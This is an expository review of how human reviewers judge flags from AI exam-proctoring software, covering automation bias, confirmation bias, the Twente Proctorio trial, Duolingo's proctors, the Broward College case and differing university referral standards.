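Agreement rates are a poor measure of how accurately proctors review flags. Proctors may agree with a detector because it is right or because they defer to it, and agreement rates don't distinguish the two. If all proctors deferred to the same detector, they would all agree with each other and uphold every false flag. Disagreement between reviewers does show error, because when two of them reach opposite verdicts on the same recording, one is wrong.

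Looking away is hard to interpret because honest test takers do it too. Shih, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *AI-assisted Gaze Detection for Proctoring Online Exams*, point out that a test taker may look at arbitrary spots while thinking, and that the video often holds too little information to show whether the person is cheating. They built a tool for Duolingo's proctors that estimates the direction of the test taker's gaze in each frame and plots the frames as points. A proctor who notices one suspicious glance can select that area of the plot and jump to every other moment when the person looked the same way.

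The tool would cluster all of Ines's glances at the wall together. A student reading notes taped to the wall would produce the same cluster, so the proctor would find the moments faster but would still have to interpret them. Shih and colleagues warn against using the plot alone to decide that someone looked away, because it shows the angle of the gaze but not where the screen is.

Eleven proctors tried the tool on 300 sessions and rated it well in a survey of their comfort and confidence. Accuracy had not yet been tested. The researchers planned to compare proctors with the tool, proctors without it, and software alone. They had no record of where test takers had really looked, so they planned to treat the majority opinion of several proctors as the correct answer. This test would reveal individual proctors' mistakes but not a mistake that most proctors share. The researchers propose calibrated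 sessions in a controlled setting as a better standard.

A checklist of visible acts can make judgements more uniform. In *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement*, a 2025 study of people who took an intelligence test at home, reviewers looked for listed signs of cheating, such as another person supplying an answer. They kept a separate list for events that were not clearly cheating, including background noise and leaving the room. They watched mostly at eight times normal speed without sound, but slowed to normal speed and listened when someone seemed to be speaking.

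Two reviewers agreed completely on which of ten randomly chosen participants had cheated. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reviewers identified only three cheaters among all 74 people on video. The odds are nearly two to one that a random ten would include none of the three, in which case the reviewers agreed only that none of the ten had cheated.

### The Twente experiment

A trial of Proctorio at the University of Twente, published in 2021, tested both the software and human reviewers on an exam in which the cheating was arranged beforehand. Bergmans and colleagues asked six of their 30 student volunteers to cheat and five others to work honestly but act nervously, by moving, looking around or muttering more than usual. The other 19 behaved as they would in a real exam.

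Six staff members divided up the recordings, so each recording had one reviewer. The reviewers didn't know which role each student had. They saw the software's marks and used them as a guide, so their judgements were not independent of the software.

| | Reviewer suspected cheating | Reviewer did not |
|---|---|---|
| Cheated (6 students) | 1 | 5 |
| Honest (24 students) | 1 | 23 |

Under the default settings, Proctorio had put none of the cheaters in its high-suspicion band. The reviewers did slightly better at finding them. They correctly suspected one cheater but also suspected one honest student. The sample is too small to conclude much more. Standard 95% confidence intervals run from under 1% to 64% for the share of cheaters caught and from under 1% to 21% for the share of honest students suspected.

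Triage partly explains the poor detection rate. Three of the six cheaters had suspicion levels too low for a full viewing. Reviewers looked only at the peaks for two of them, both at 25, and spot-checked the third, at 13. But reviewers also missed two of the three cheaters whose recordings qualified for a full viewing. The one they caught had the highest level of the six, at 48.

Reviewers may not have watched the whole recording even in a full viewing. They reported that doing so was "very boring" and that they could not concentrate for long. All of them switched to clicking on the moments that the software had highlighted. Many of those moments were innocent. Some students had many sound flags because of noise outside, and others were flagged for looking away when they were restless or working out an answer on paper.

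A reviewer who watches only the flagged clips won't see cheating that the software missed. An honest student with many flags gets most of the reviewer's attention, but only in short clips chosen because something in them looked unusual. Ines's instructor would see her lips move a dozen times and might never see the half hour in which she sat still and typed.

The experiment probably understates how well reviewers catch ordinary cheating. The cheaters were computer science students who could plan together, and the researchers had asked them to concentrate on technical methods. No one's grade depended on the exam, so the cheaters may have been calmer than in a real one. The experiment is also a weak test of how reviewers handle false flags, because no reviewer had to clear an honest student who had a red score.

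### Teaching assistants and schoolteachers

The reviewers at Duolingo were trained specialists who do this work every day, while most university reviewers are instructors who do it a few times a term. No published experiment seems to have tested how well instructors or misconduct panels judge proctoring flags when the researchers know which students cheated, although a small one could easily have escaped notice. Two studies come fairly close.

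In *A Visual Analytics Approach to Facilitate the Proctoring of Online Exams* (2021), 16 postgraduates, all current or former teaching assistants, looked for cheating in clips from a mock exam. Each judged two sets of 20 clips, half of which showed a student who, by their own account, was cheating at that point. They reviewed one set with only the webcam video and the other with a tool that charted head and mouse movements and marked suspicious moments. The researchers gave them ten minutes for about 15 minutes of footage, to imitate proctors who don't have time to watch everything.

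With video alone, the assistants were right 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With the tool, they were right 89% of the time and finished about a minute and a half sooner. Some watched every clip to check whether the tool was reliable, while others trusted its marks and skipped unmarked clips.

The 61% suggests that people with teaching experience but no proctoring training can tell little from a webcam video watched in a hurry. The 89% is encouraging for automated marks, but the tool's designers ran the test. The tool also supplied mouse data that the video lacked, so the gain doesn't come from the marks alone. The overall accuracy also doesn't show how the assistants handled innocent moments that the tool had marked. In one recording, for example, the tool marked a student's head positions as abnormal when the student was only having a drink, although the same student also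 cheated on that question.

The teachers and proctors whom the designers consulted wanted to compare a student's behaviour on one question with the same student's behaviour on the others, and with what classmates did on the same question. Some people are always restless, and a long question makes many people turn their heads. If Ines looks at the wall on easy and hard questions alike, the habit looks much less like a search for answers. If she does it only on hard questions, as she does here, her classmates' recordings might still show that those questions made everyone look away.

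The other study, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), gave 1,339 Greek schoolteachers a piece of student work with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The proposed mark was always wrong, as some teachers saw work that deserved an 8 and others saw work that deserved a 2. Each of the five answers was labelled correct or incorrect, so a teacher could work out the fair mark by counting. The researchers told some teachers that the proposed mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI system, then asked each teacher for their own mark.

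When the proposed mark was too low, teachers who believed a colleague had given it ended up 1.4 points away from the fair mark on average. Those who believed it came from AI ended up about 0.3 points, or 22%, further away. When the proposed mark was too high, its supposed source made no significant difference.

A false flag, like the mark that was too low, is an error against the student, so the experiment gives some reason to expect that instructors would correct a false flag less readily than the same suspicion from a colleague. The comparison is loose, because a teacher can calculate the right grade but can't calculate whether Ines was cheating from a recording of her looking at a wall. Still, the teachers in the experiment had everything they needed to find the error, and many left part of it uncorrected even when they thought a colleague had made it.

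Instructors might still do better than Duolingo's proctors in some respects. They know the exam, review fewer sessions, and can ask the student what happened, which the proctors in the experiment could not do. But they usually lack the measures that Duolingo credits for its proctors' consistency, such as regular monitoring and retraining for people whose decisions stand out. An instructor who upholds a false flag may never learn that it was false, and the university may not either.

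## Why do reviewers accept a wrong flag?

The fake flags in Duolingo's experiment changed proctors' decisions, but the experiment doesn't show how. Psychologists offer two main explanations. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and interpret evidence in ways that fit what one already suspects. An instructor with automation bias may uphold a flag after barely looking at the recording, while one with confirmation bias may study the recording closely and see cheating in it.

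Most research on both comes from tasks other than exam review, such as monitoring aircraft instruments, reading mammograms and comparing fingerprints. Apart from the Duolingo experiment, the claims below about exam review are largely inferences from those tasks.

### Automation bias

Automation bias produces errors of commission, in which people act on a wrong cue, as when an instructor upholds a false flag. It also produces errors of omission, in which people miss something because the system didn't mark it, as when an instructor overlooks a cheater whose session has no flags. The Twente reviewers risked errors of omission because they clicked from one highlighted moment to the next.

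In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both errors in a simulated flight task. Eighty students took part, according to Skitka's project report, *Automation*. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 such events over eight trials of just over eight minutes each.

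Half of the students had only the instruments. The others also had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. The researchers told this group that the instruments were always right but that the aid was sometimes wrong. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six that the aid failed to announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
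| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 (65%) | No instructions given |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students with the aid did better overall because it was usually right, but they did much worse on the few events where it failed. Flags could have the same effect on exam review, improving the average decision but leading to worse decisions about the honest students whom the software flags.

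On average, the students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were. Students who gave lower estimates followed fewer of its wrong instructions, but the group as a whole still followed about two-thirds of them, even though the instruments showed the error. Students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds.

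In a follow-up experiment with 144 students, Skitka found no significant effect from adding a second crew member, putting the word "Verify" beside each instruction, or telling students that they must check the aid. Students who learned about the two kinds of error followed fewer wrong instructions, 2.59 out of six compared with 3.84 after the normal training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

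Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today (2000) described simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. The researchers had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire, and the pilots said afterwards that the warning alone wasn't enough to diagnose one. An instructor could likewise agree that a flag is not a finding of misconduct and still treat it as one.

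An instructor reviewing an exam can pause the recording and has no aircraft to steer, so checking should be easier than in these tasks. But the students in the flight task could get a definite answer by looking at a gauge, while an exam recording may contain nothing that establishes whether a student cheated.

### How people check newer AI systems

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants in total. Many found that wrong AI advice made people's decisions worse, though professional experience usually gave some protection. In one study, radiologists saw heat maps of areas an AI system had marked as suspicious. The maps improved their accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas. A timeline of proctoring flags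 directs a reviewer's attention in much the same way.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found one of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Most instructors probably resemble the inexperienced group when they review proctoring footage, however well they know their subject.

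People also catch some kinds of error more often than others. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted. A false flag for looking away is more like the second kind, because the student did look away and the reviewer has to judge whether that is evidence of cheating.

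Participants also corrected the AI less often if they had to supply the right figure themselves. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, although Beck and colleagues measured attitudes for less than half of the sample.

Other studies found little or no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, and the evidence was much weaker when experts did work that resembled their jobs. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), both West Point cadets and members of the public rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed wrong advice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in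 real clinics, found no sign that doctors were simply adopting the chatbot's assessments.

The bias therefore depends on the task. Romeo and Conti note that people are more likely to trust a system too much when its output is hard to verify. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), for example, people who saw wrong AI answers adopted them more often than not on the 122 questions where human judgement was most needed. Recordings of students looking away are also hard to verify, which is a reason to expect automation bias among instructors, even though some experts resist it in their own work.

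### Confirmation bias and context effects

Forensic examiners can read evidence differently when they know the suspected answer. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) summarizes the main findings. In one experiment, fingerprint examiners looked again at prints they had already judged, this time believing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. They changed 17% of their earlier judgements, although the prints were the same. The effect was stronger for difficult prints.

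In another experiment, researchers shuffled the results of a fingerprint database search before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and declared it a match more often, whether or not it was one. Proctoring dashboards also rank students by suspicion score, highest first, but nobody seems to have tested whether a student's rank changes how an instructor interprets the video.

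Stewart and Kukucka ran an experiment in which 149 members of the public compared a photo of a criminal suspect with three similar-looking faces, none of which was the suspect's. In one task, the researchers randomly gave each face a "confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84. Participants rated the face with the highest score as most similar to the suspect, at 4.21 out of 7, against 3.58 and 3.20 for the others. But they were no more likely to pick it as the culprit.

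In the other task, the researchers attached random biographical details to the faces. Among participants who picked someone, 51% chose the man said to have committed similar crimes, 26% the man said to have been in prison at the time, and 23% the man said to have served in the military. The claim of past crimes affected the choice in a way that the scores had not. The two tasks aren't directly comparable, because all the faces were of White men in the first and Black men in the second.

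An instructor may have both kinds of information. A suspicion score of 61 might make Ines's glances at the wall look more furtive without leading to an accusation on its own. If the instructor also knows that her marks jumped from 50 to 90, the glances might seem to explain the jump. Unlike the random biographies in the experiment, the jump is relevant to whether she cheated. But the instructor counts it twice if it changes how they interpret the glances and they then cite the glances as separate evidence.

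A flag can also strengthen an instructor's existing suspicion. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes a pathology experiment in which AI advice that matched a pathologist's own wrong estimate reinforced the mistake. Romeo and Conti report that participants in an employment study followed algorithmic advice selectively, when it fitted their stereotypes. Participants were more inclined to end the contracts of low-scoring teachers with Moroccan-sounding names than those of Dutch teachers with similar scores. If instructors behave the same way, a false flag is most dangerous for students they already distrust.

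### One clip, with and without a red label

Suppose Tomas, another student in Ines's class, glances down for four seconds before he answers a question. The camera doesn't show his desk, so he might be looking at a phone, permitted scratch paper, his keyboard or nothing. His instructor first watches the clip without a label, then watches it again with a red label that reads "high suspicion".

| Step | No label | Red label, with automation bias | Red label, with confirmation bias |
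|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What is he doing? | Is there a reason to overrule the software? | What is he hiding? |
| Search | Watches the clip and some of what surrounds it | Stops after the clip | Looks for more glances down |
| Reading the glance | Could be thinking or typing | Leaves the meaning to the software | Four seconds seems long enough to read an answer |
| Evidence in his favour | Notes that he got the question wrong | Doesn't check his answer | Assumes that he copied badly |
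| Decision | No action | Upholds the flag because the software raised it | Upholds the flag because the video seems to confirm it |

If this glance triggered the label, the instructor learns nothing new about the glance from the label. A label for the whole session could add information, because Tomas may have looked down many other times. In that case, the instructor needs to watch those moments as well.

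The table is an illustration, and no published experiment seems to have tested it with exam recordings. The closest parallel is *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), in which 150 people read witness statements and rated the probability that a defendant was guilty as low, medium or high. Some participants saw an AI assessment before giving their own judgement, and others saw it afterwards. In one of the three cases, the AI assessment contradicted the statements.

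In that case, 66.2% of those who judged first gave the right answer, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the wrong assessment. After the first group saw the assessment and could confirm or change their answers, only 43.2% of them were right, which was not significantly better than the other group's 34.2% at the same step. Seeing the recording before the label might therefore give Tomas only limited protection if the instructor can change the decision later. The AI assessment helped when it was correct. Of those who saw it first, 63.2% got both of the other cases right, compared with 35.1% of those who judged first.

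Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong assessment outright, and most of the others who got the case wrong chose "medium". Tomas's instructor may likewise move from "no concern" to "not sure" without becoming convinced that he cheated. At a university such as Ohio State, where instructors must report all suspected misconduct, that doubt could be enough for a referral.

Most of the witness statements in the experiment pointed clearly to guilt or innocence. Tomas's clip is more ambiguous, so the label could have a larger effect, as the fake context did with difficult fingerprints.

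Duolingo's experiment is the only direct evidence that a false flag changes a reviewer's decision about an exam recording, and it fits both explanations. Under the old guidelines, some proctors may have seen odd typing because the flag led them to expect it, while others may have just left the flag in place. The new guidelines addressed both problems at once, so the improvement doesn't show which was more common.

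### When false alarms teach people to ignore flags

Reviewers can also trust a system too little. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes misuse, in which people rely too much on automation, from disuse, in which they neglect it, and notes that false alarms often cause disuse.

Suppose three students in a class of 150 cheat, and the software flags two of them along with 15 of the 147 honest students. An instructor who dismisses all 17 flags without looking will be right about 15 of them and will probably never learn that the other two students cheated. After several exams like this, opening the flags can seem pointless.

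People may be slower to draw that lesson than the example suggests. According to Romeo and Conti, a system's failures, especially the first, can greatly reduce trust in it. But Beck and colleagues found that participants whose first three AI suggestions were wrong responded to the next seven in much the same way as participants whose first three were correct. Their study used a single short task, while an instructor may see false flags for years. The low review rate in the Iowa audit is consistent with instructors having learned to ignore flags, but it has other possible explanations.

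An instructor who ignores most flags can still accept a false one. After thirty flags for barking dogs and slammed doors, an instructor may stop opening low-level flags. A red label is rarer and looks more serious, so the instructor might assume the flag is real and not check it either. By then the instructor has also had little recent practice in interpreting ambiguous recordings.

Instructors are probably more likely to dismiss a flag because a referral requires forms and evidence, while a dismissal takes little or no work. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people chose an option less often when it meant extra work. If instructors respond the same way, many will dismiss doubtful flags. This may help explain the small number of referrals at the University of Texas at Austin.

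### The Broward College case

A case at Broward College, a community college in Florida, shows how looking down can lead to a penalty. Honorlock flagged a 17-year-old student during a biology exam in February 2022. The student, who is Black, told The New York Times that she had been "wrongfully accused of academic dishonesty by an algorithm". Kashmir Hill reported the case in the newspaper on May 27, 2022, and UCLA Faculty Association's *The NY Times carries a cautionary tale about remote education* (2022) reproduces the opening of her article.

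However, people made the accusation. Hill reported that the instructor reviewed the video and told the student that she had often looked down and away from the screen before answering questions. The instructor gave her a zero and referred the case to the dean of student affairs. The student replied that looking down was not a sign of dishonesty.

Hill watched a 50-second clip from the start of the exam. The student scrolled through four questions without answering any, and she seemed to look down after reading each one, once for as long as ten seconds. The clip didn't show what she was looking at. When the student met the dean and the instructor, she said that she looks down to think and fiddles with her hands to jog her memory, but they didn't accept this. The college found her responsible for "noncompliance with directions", her zero remained, and she received a warning on her record.

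A spokeswoman for the college said privacy law prevented her from discussing the case. She told Hill that faculty use their best judgement about what they see in Honorlock reports. She also said a first warning for dishonesty would stay on a student's record but would not prevent them from graduating or transferring credits.

The instructor reviewed the flagged recording before the student was accused. But her looking down was both the reason for suspicion and the proof against her, and Hill's article mentions no corroboration, such as a phone, notes or unusual answers. The college may have had other evidence that it couldn't discuss. The formal finding also doesn't rule out that the college punished her for breaking an instruction about where to look, without deciding whether she had cheated.

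Nobody outside the college can tell from the report whether the flag was false or whether it changed how the instructor saw the video. An instructor who saw the same clip without a flag might have reached the same conclusion. But the flag did draw attention to a student whose recording might otherwise have gone unwatched.

### Lack of time, fear of missing cheats and reasonable trust

Reviewers might also accept wrong flags for simpler reasons, such as lack of time. An instructor with 180 flags and a free hour can't examine each one carefully. Research on the effect of time pressure is mixed. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which people with less time were drawn more strongly towards the AI's suggestion, though the effect was weaker in logical tasks such as spatial reasoning. In the pathology experiment described in *What's the Difference?*, time pressure made AI advice less likely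 to reinforce a pathologist's mistake. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, also calls the role of time limits ambiguous.

Lack of time explains why reviewers leave flags unopened better than it explains why they uphold wrong ones. Duolingo's proctors reviewed recordings as their job, yet they accepted half of the fake flags at first.

Some reviewers may worry more about missing a cheater than about accusing an honest student. Let A be the harm that a reviewer sees in a wrong accusation, and M the harm in a missed cheater. A reviewer who wants to minimize expected harm upholds a flag when the probability p that the student cheated satisfies:

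p > A ÷ (A + M)

If a reviewer considers missing a cheater and accusing an innocent student equally bad, they will uphold a flag when they think the chance of cheating is above 50%. If missing a cheater seems four times as bad, that threshold falls to 20%, and the reviewer will uphold flags on many students who are probably innocent. This reviewer could uphold a false flag without misreading the recording.

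Strictness alone can't explain Duolingo's results, because a strict proctor would also have failed many of the same sessions without a flag. The flag must have raised either the proctors' suspicion or their fear of missing a cheater. The fear is plausible because a miss looks worse when the software has recorded a warning, but no one seems to have measured it in exam reviewers. University instructors may worry more about making an accusation, since it can lead to paperwork, a hearing and a dispute with the student.

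The last explanation is that the reviewers' trust is reasonable. The students in the flight task did better overall with the aid, and people often have good reason to follow a tool that is usually right. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" can misdescribe why people make errors with computer support, which can lead to ineffective remedies. If most of Duolingo's genuine copy-typing flags were correct, its proctors had learned from experience to expect a flag to be right.

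How much trust a flag deserves depends on how common cheating is as well as on the detector. Duolingo's model flags about 1% of people who are not copy-typing. Suppose that it also catches 90% of those who are:

- If 5% of 1,000 test takers copy-type, the model flags 45 of them and about 10 honest people, so roughly 83% of its flags are correct.
- If 1% copy-type, it flags 9 of them and about 10 honest people, so fewer than half of its flags are correct.

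Flags for looking away or for noise deserve less trust, because Respondus and Tufts warn that false positives outnumber true ones. An instructor who upholds such a flag in the belief that the software is usually right is mistaken, perhaps because nobody has told them how often it is wrong.

Even when trust is reasonable, a reviewer who always defers gives no protection to the honest students among those flagged. In the flight task, the students knew that the aid could be wrong and the instruments couldn't, but they often followed the aid anyway. Reasonable trust alone doesn't easily explain this, although the joystick task competed for their attention. Researchers could test whether reasonable trust explains deference in exam review by planting false flags and telling some proctors the detector is usually right and others it is usually wrong. If reasonable trust is the main cause, proctors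 who believe the detector is usually wrong should reject nearly all flags that the recording doesn't support.

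## Why do similar flags lead to different outcomes?

Students who behave alike in an exam can have different outcomes because each instructor chooses what the software flags and which sessions to open. Instructors differ in how well they know the software and their students, and universities set different standards for a referral. These differences would lead reviewers to disagree even if they had no automation bias or confirmation bias.

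### Settings

*Educators' Perspectives of Using (or Not Using) Online Exam Proctoring* (Balash, Korkes and colleagues, 2023) surveyed instructors at George Washington University who had taught in 2020–21. Of the 125 who completed the survey, 26 (21%) had used online proctoring. Twenty-one of them had turned on a lockdown browser, which blocks other websites and programs. Thirteen had recorded the webcam, 11 the microphone and 8 the screen, and 8 had used eye tracking. Fewer than a third of the 26 could therefore have received an eye-tracking flag about Ines, and most would have had no recording of her voice.

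Six instructors said their department required proctoring to make assessment more uniform, including one whose courses came with the software already set up. Another instructor stopped using the camera halfway through, partly because it would be so hard to prove cheating. That instructor's students may have taken one exam on camera and the next off camera.

Instructors who record the same things can still weight them differently. Bergmans and colleagues scored the same 40 recorded sessions under Proctorio's default profile, their audio profile and a keystroke profile. The keystroke profile doubled the weight of copying and pasting and gave typing a weight of 2 instead of 0. It also compared each student's typing, mouse movement, scrolling and clicking with the group's. The counts below are calculated from the published scores.

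| | Default profile | Audio profile | Keystroke profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with low suspicion (0–35) | 26 | 3 | 2 |
| Sessions with medium suspicion (36–59) | 14 | 28 | 31 |
| Sessions with high suspicion (60 or more) | 0 | 9 | 7 |
| Rank of a student who cheated through an audio call | 13th | 7th | 7th |
| Rank of the session that came second by default | 2nd | 14th | 13th |

The session in the last row scored 49 under the default profile and 53 under the audio profile. It fell twelve places because many other scores rose by more.

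When the researchers built the two stricter profiles, they knew who had cheated, which no instructor does. They chose weights to expose those students without accusing the honest ones. Even so, they found no combination of settings that would lift three of the six cheaters into the top fifth of scores. An instructor who only makes the settings stricter will put more students under suspicion, but not necessarily the ones who cheated.

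Different exams can justify different settings. For example, an instructor whose students work on paper has good reason to give little weight to looking down. But two instructors who give the same exam under the same rules have no such reason to use different settings, and their students might fairly object if only one treats a murmur as suspicious.

### The cut-off for review

Many instructors open only the sessions above a certain score or rank, mostly to save time. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026) reports that participants in a workshop on computing courses said recorded exams with AI flags and human review had increased the reviewing workload.

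The Technical University of Eindhoven advises checking the top 20% of suspicion levels by hand, which keeps that burden predictable. In a class of 150, this always selects 30 students, no matter how many of them cheated. The table below assumes the best case, in which the software ranks every cheater above every honest student.

| Cheaters in a class of 150 | Honest students among the 30 selected | Cheaters left out |
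|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 3 | 27 | 0 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 0 | 30 |

An honest student loses little if the instructor watches the recording, finds nothing and dismisses the flag. But a high rank may itself make the instructor more suspicious, as the top position did for the fingerprint examiners.

Real rankings are also far from perfect. In the Twente trial, six of the 30 students cheated, and the default profile ranked only one of them in the top fifth, a group of six. Six students drawn at random would have included 1.2 cheaters on average. The trial is too small to show how the rule performs elsewhere, but it gives no sign that the default ranking was better than random selection.

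A student's rank also depends on the rest of the class. Ines's level of 61 might put her fifth in a class of quiet students and fortieth in a class where many students live with noisy families. Under the Eindhoven rule, only the instructor of the quiet class would have to open her session.

A fixed cut-off score avoids part of this problem but makes the settings matter more. At Twente, a cut-off of 60 would have selected between zero and nine of the 40 sessions, depending on the settings profile. Taking the top fifth would have selected eight sessions under every profile, apart from ties.

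Fauss and Choi (2025), researchers at the testing organization ETS, propose a detection rule that limits false alarms separately for each group of test takers. In symbols, the rule must satisfy this condition for every group g:

P(flag | honest, group g) ≤ α

Here α is the highest false-alarm rate the test's administrators will accept. If α is 2% and 147 students are honest, the rule should flag no more than about three of them on average, while the Eindhoven rule selects at least 27. The number of flags could also rise when more students cheat. But Fauss and Choi illustrate their rule with synthetic data. To apply it, an instructor would need to know how honest students in each group usually score, and a single class is too small to show that.

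Duolingo doesn't need a cut-off for its English test because a proctor reviews every session. Few instructors have time for that.

### What the reviewer knows

Proctoring companies stress that the final judge is a knowledgeable human, such as the course instructor, according to *Good proctor or "Big Brother"?* (2020), a paper on the ethics of proctoring. Some flags require little knowledge. Almost anyone can see that a different person has sat down to take the exam, for example. For most other flags, the reviewer needs to understand several things that have nothing to do with the subject of the exam:

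- What triggers the flag. Respondus Monitor raises a missing-face flag when it has not detected a face for a certain time, according to Klum, in *Algorithm Fairness and Respondus Monitor Proctoring*. The student may have left, but may also have turned away or sat in poor light.
- What the student's accommodations look like on video. Chico State warns that permitted behaviours and assistive technology can set off flags. The absence of an approved accommodation doesn't settle the question either. Duolingo (2025) reports that test takers from countries with limited disability support were less likely to request accommodations, even when they might have benefited.
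- How equipment fails. An instructor in the George Washington survey pointed out that nobody can tell until after the exam whether a student's webcam and microphone were working. At Twente, Proctorio flagged the odd screen resolution of cheaters who ran a second operating system in a window, but it also flagged many honest students for irregular resolution.
- What an activity report leaves out. Reviewers often need a screen recording to interpret an entry for leaving the exam page, but only 8 of the 26 proctoring users at George Washington had made one.

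Balash and colleagues asked all 125 instructors to describe in their own words how proctoring tools work. About half (65) described how the tools monitor students, but only 19 mentioned that the tools record and flag anomalies. Another 32 said they didn't know how the tools work. This is weak evidence about the people who review flags, because 99 of the 125 had not used proctoring and the researchers didn't separate their answers from those of instructors who had.

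The survey may also make instructors look better informed than they were. Balash and colleagues emailed 3,460 people and received 152 responses, and instructors who cared about proctoring were probably more likely to reply. The researchers add that respondents may have overstated their awareness because they thought they were expected to be informed.

Only 10 of the 26 users said the software had reported any potential cheating, so the others may have had little practice judging reports. Three users described inconsistencies in the reports, including at least one false positive and one false negative. Two suspected that some of their students had cheated but could not determine which ones.

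Many of the instructors wanted training. Five years after the survey, Chico State still does not require it, according to the university's September 2026 FAQ for faculty. The university expects instructors to understand the settings, the student's experience of the exam, accessibility and how to interpret results before they use Proctorio. It offers training on these subjects, but instructors can interpret flags without taking it.

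Training would probably reduce the differences between instructors without removing them. In Skitka's flight experiment, students who learned about automation errors still followed many of the aid's wrong instructions. Instructors trained on the software also won't know that Ines has permission to read aloud unless they look it up or ask her.

### The standard for referral

Instructors who interpret a recording the same way may still have to meet different standards to refer the student. According to the University of Alberta's *Proving Academic Misconduct*, an instructor needs only a "reasonable suspicion" to refer a case. The dean or a discipline officer then decides it on the balance of probabilities, which the university describes as "50% + 1 certain". Florida State University's guide to Honorlock requires the instructor to apply that higher standard, called a preponderance of evidence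 in the US, after talking with the student and before starting the formal process.

Alberta's page describes its rules as of September 2025, and Florida State's guide dates from August 2021. Either university may have changed its rules since.

Suppose an instructor at each university thinks there is a 30% chance that Ines was reading the questions to a helper. The instructor at Alberta could refer her, since a 30% chance could well be a reasonable suspicion, although the university gives no number. The instructor at Florida State would not be allowed to refer her. If both estimates are well calibrated, 70 out of every 100 students with evidence like this are innocent.

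Alberta's lower standard is reasonable only if the dean examines the evidence afresh. The rules imply that the dean should, because they put the burden of proof on the university and require the decision-maker to give written reasons and list the evidence reviewed. If the dean assumed that the instructor had already settled the matter, nobody would have properly applied the higher standard.

Florida State has a good reason to require more from the instructor. The student and instructor there can agree to settle the case without a hearing, so the instructor may be the only person who weighs the evidence. Ines's case could therefore end in the same finding at both universities, but at Alberta she might have to answer a formal allegation first, unless a separate rule required corroboration.

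People applying the standard can also disagree about what the student did wrong. In one of Alberta's examples, two proctors see a pair of students whispering, pointing at each other's papers, and erasing and writing. The students say they were arranging to take the bus home. Alberta considers the evidence sufficient partly because the exam rules forbid talking. If Ines's exam has the same rule, one decision-maker might count her reading aloud as evidence of cheating, while another might treat it as only a breach of the rule or as nothing worth pursuing.

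Florida State's guide may also lead to unequal treatment. It tells an instructor who suspects a violation to first email the university and ask whether the student has a prior record. The university has to check at some point, because the record may affect how the case can proceed, but the guide puts this check before the meeting with the student. An instructor who learns about an old plagiarism case may then find Ines's glances at the wall more suspicious, just as random claims about past crimes swayed participants in the face-matching experiment. The university could reduce this risk by asking the instructor to write down a judgement of the recording before it reveals the record.

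### Strict and lenient reviewers

No published study seems to have measured how much instructors vary in referring students after proctored exams. The closest evidence comes from Duolingo's English test, where Belzak, Lockwood and Attali (2024), in *Measuring Variability in Proctor Decision Making on High-Stakes Assessments*, found that some proctors were systematically stricter than others and that these differences resembled personal traits. A test taker's result therefore depends partly on which proctor reviews the recording.

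Instructors probably vary more than these proctors, because they don't get the monitoring and retraining that Duolingo provides and may never see how colleagues judge a similar recording. One instructor at George Washington turned off Respondus's missing-face warnings and later watched the recordings only for "egregious violations". A colleague who investigates every missing face would reach different conclusions about many of the same students.

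Some instructors may also deal with a suspicion without referring it. Participants in the workshop on computing courses discussed homework that an AI might have written. When misconduct cannot be established, they favoured giving the homework less weight in the grade and an oral assessment more. If exam instructors did the same, a suspicion that led to a hearing in one class would lead to an oral assessment in another. The integrity office would see only the first case, so its records would understate how differently instructors act.

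Reviewers may also be more lenient towards people whose nationality is similar to their own, as Duolingo's proctors were in the 2025 fairness study by Belzak and colleagues. Duolingo says gaze behaviour can vary widely across cultures and an unconventional gaze isn't suspicious in itself, so some proctors may be misreading unfamiliar habits.

The study suggests that AI signals reduce this bias, but Belzak and colleagues say this needs more research. AI signals may tend to concern violations with clearer evidence, which could explain the smaller bias. A proctor who is shown the text that a test taker copied has less to interpret than one who sees a test taker glance to the side.

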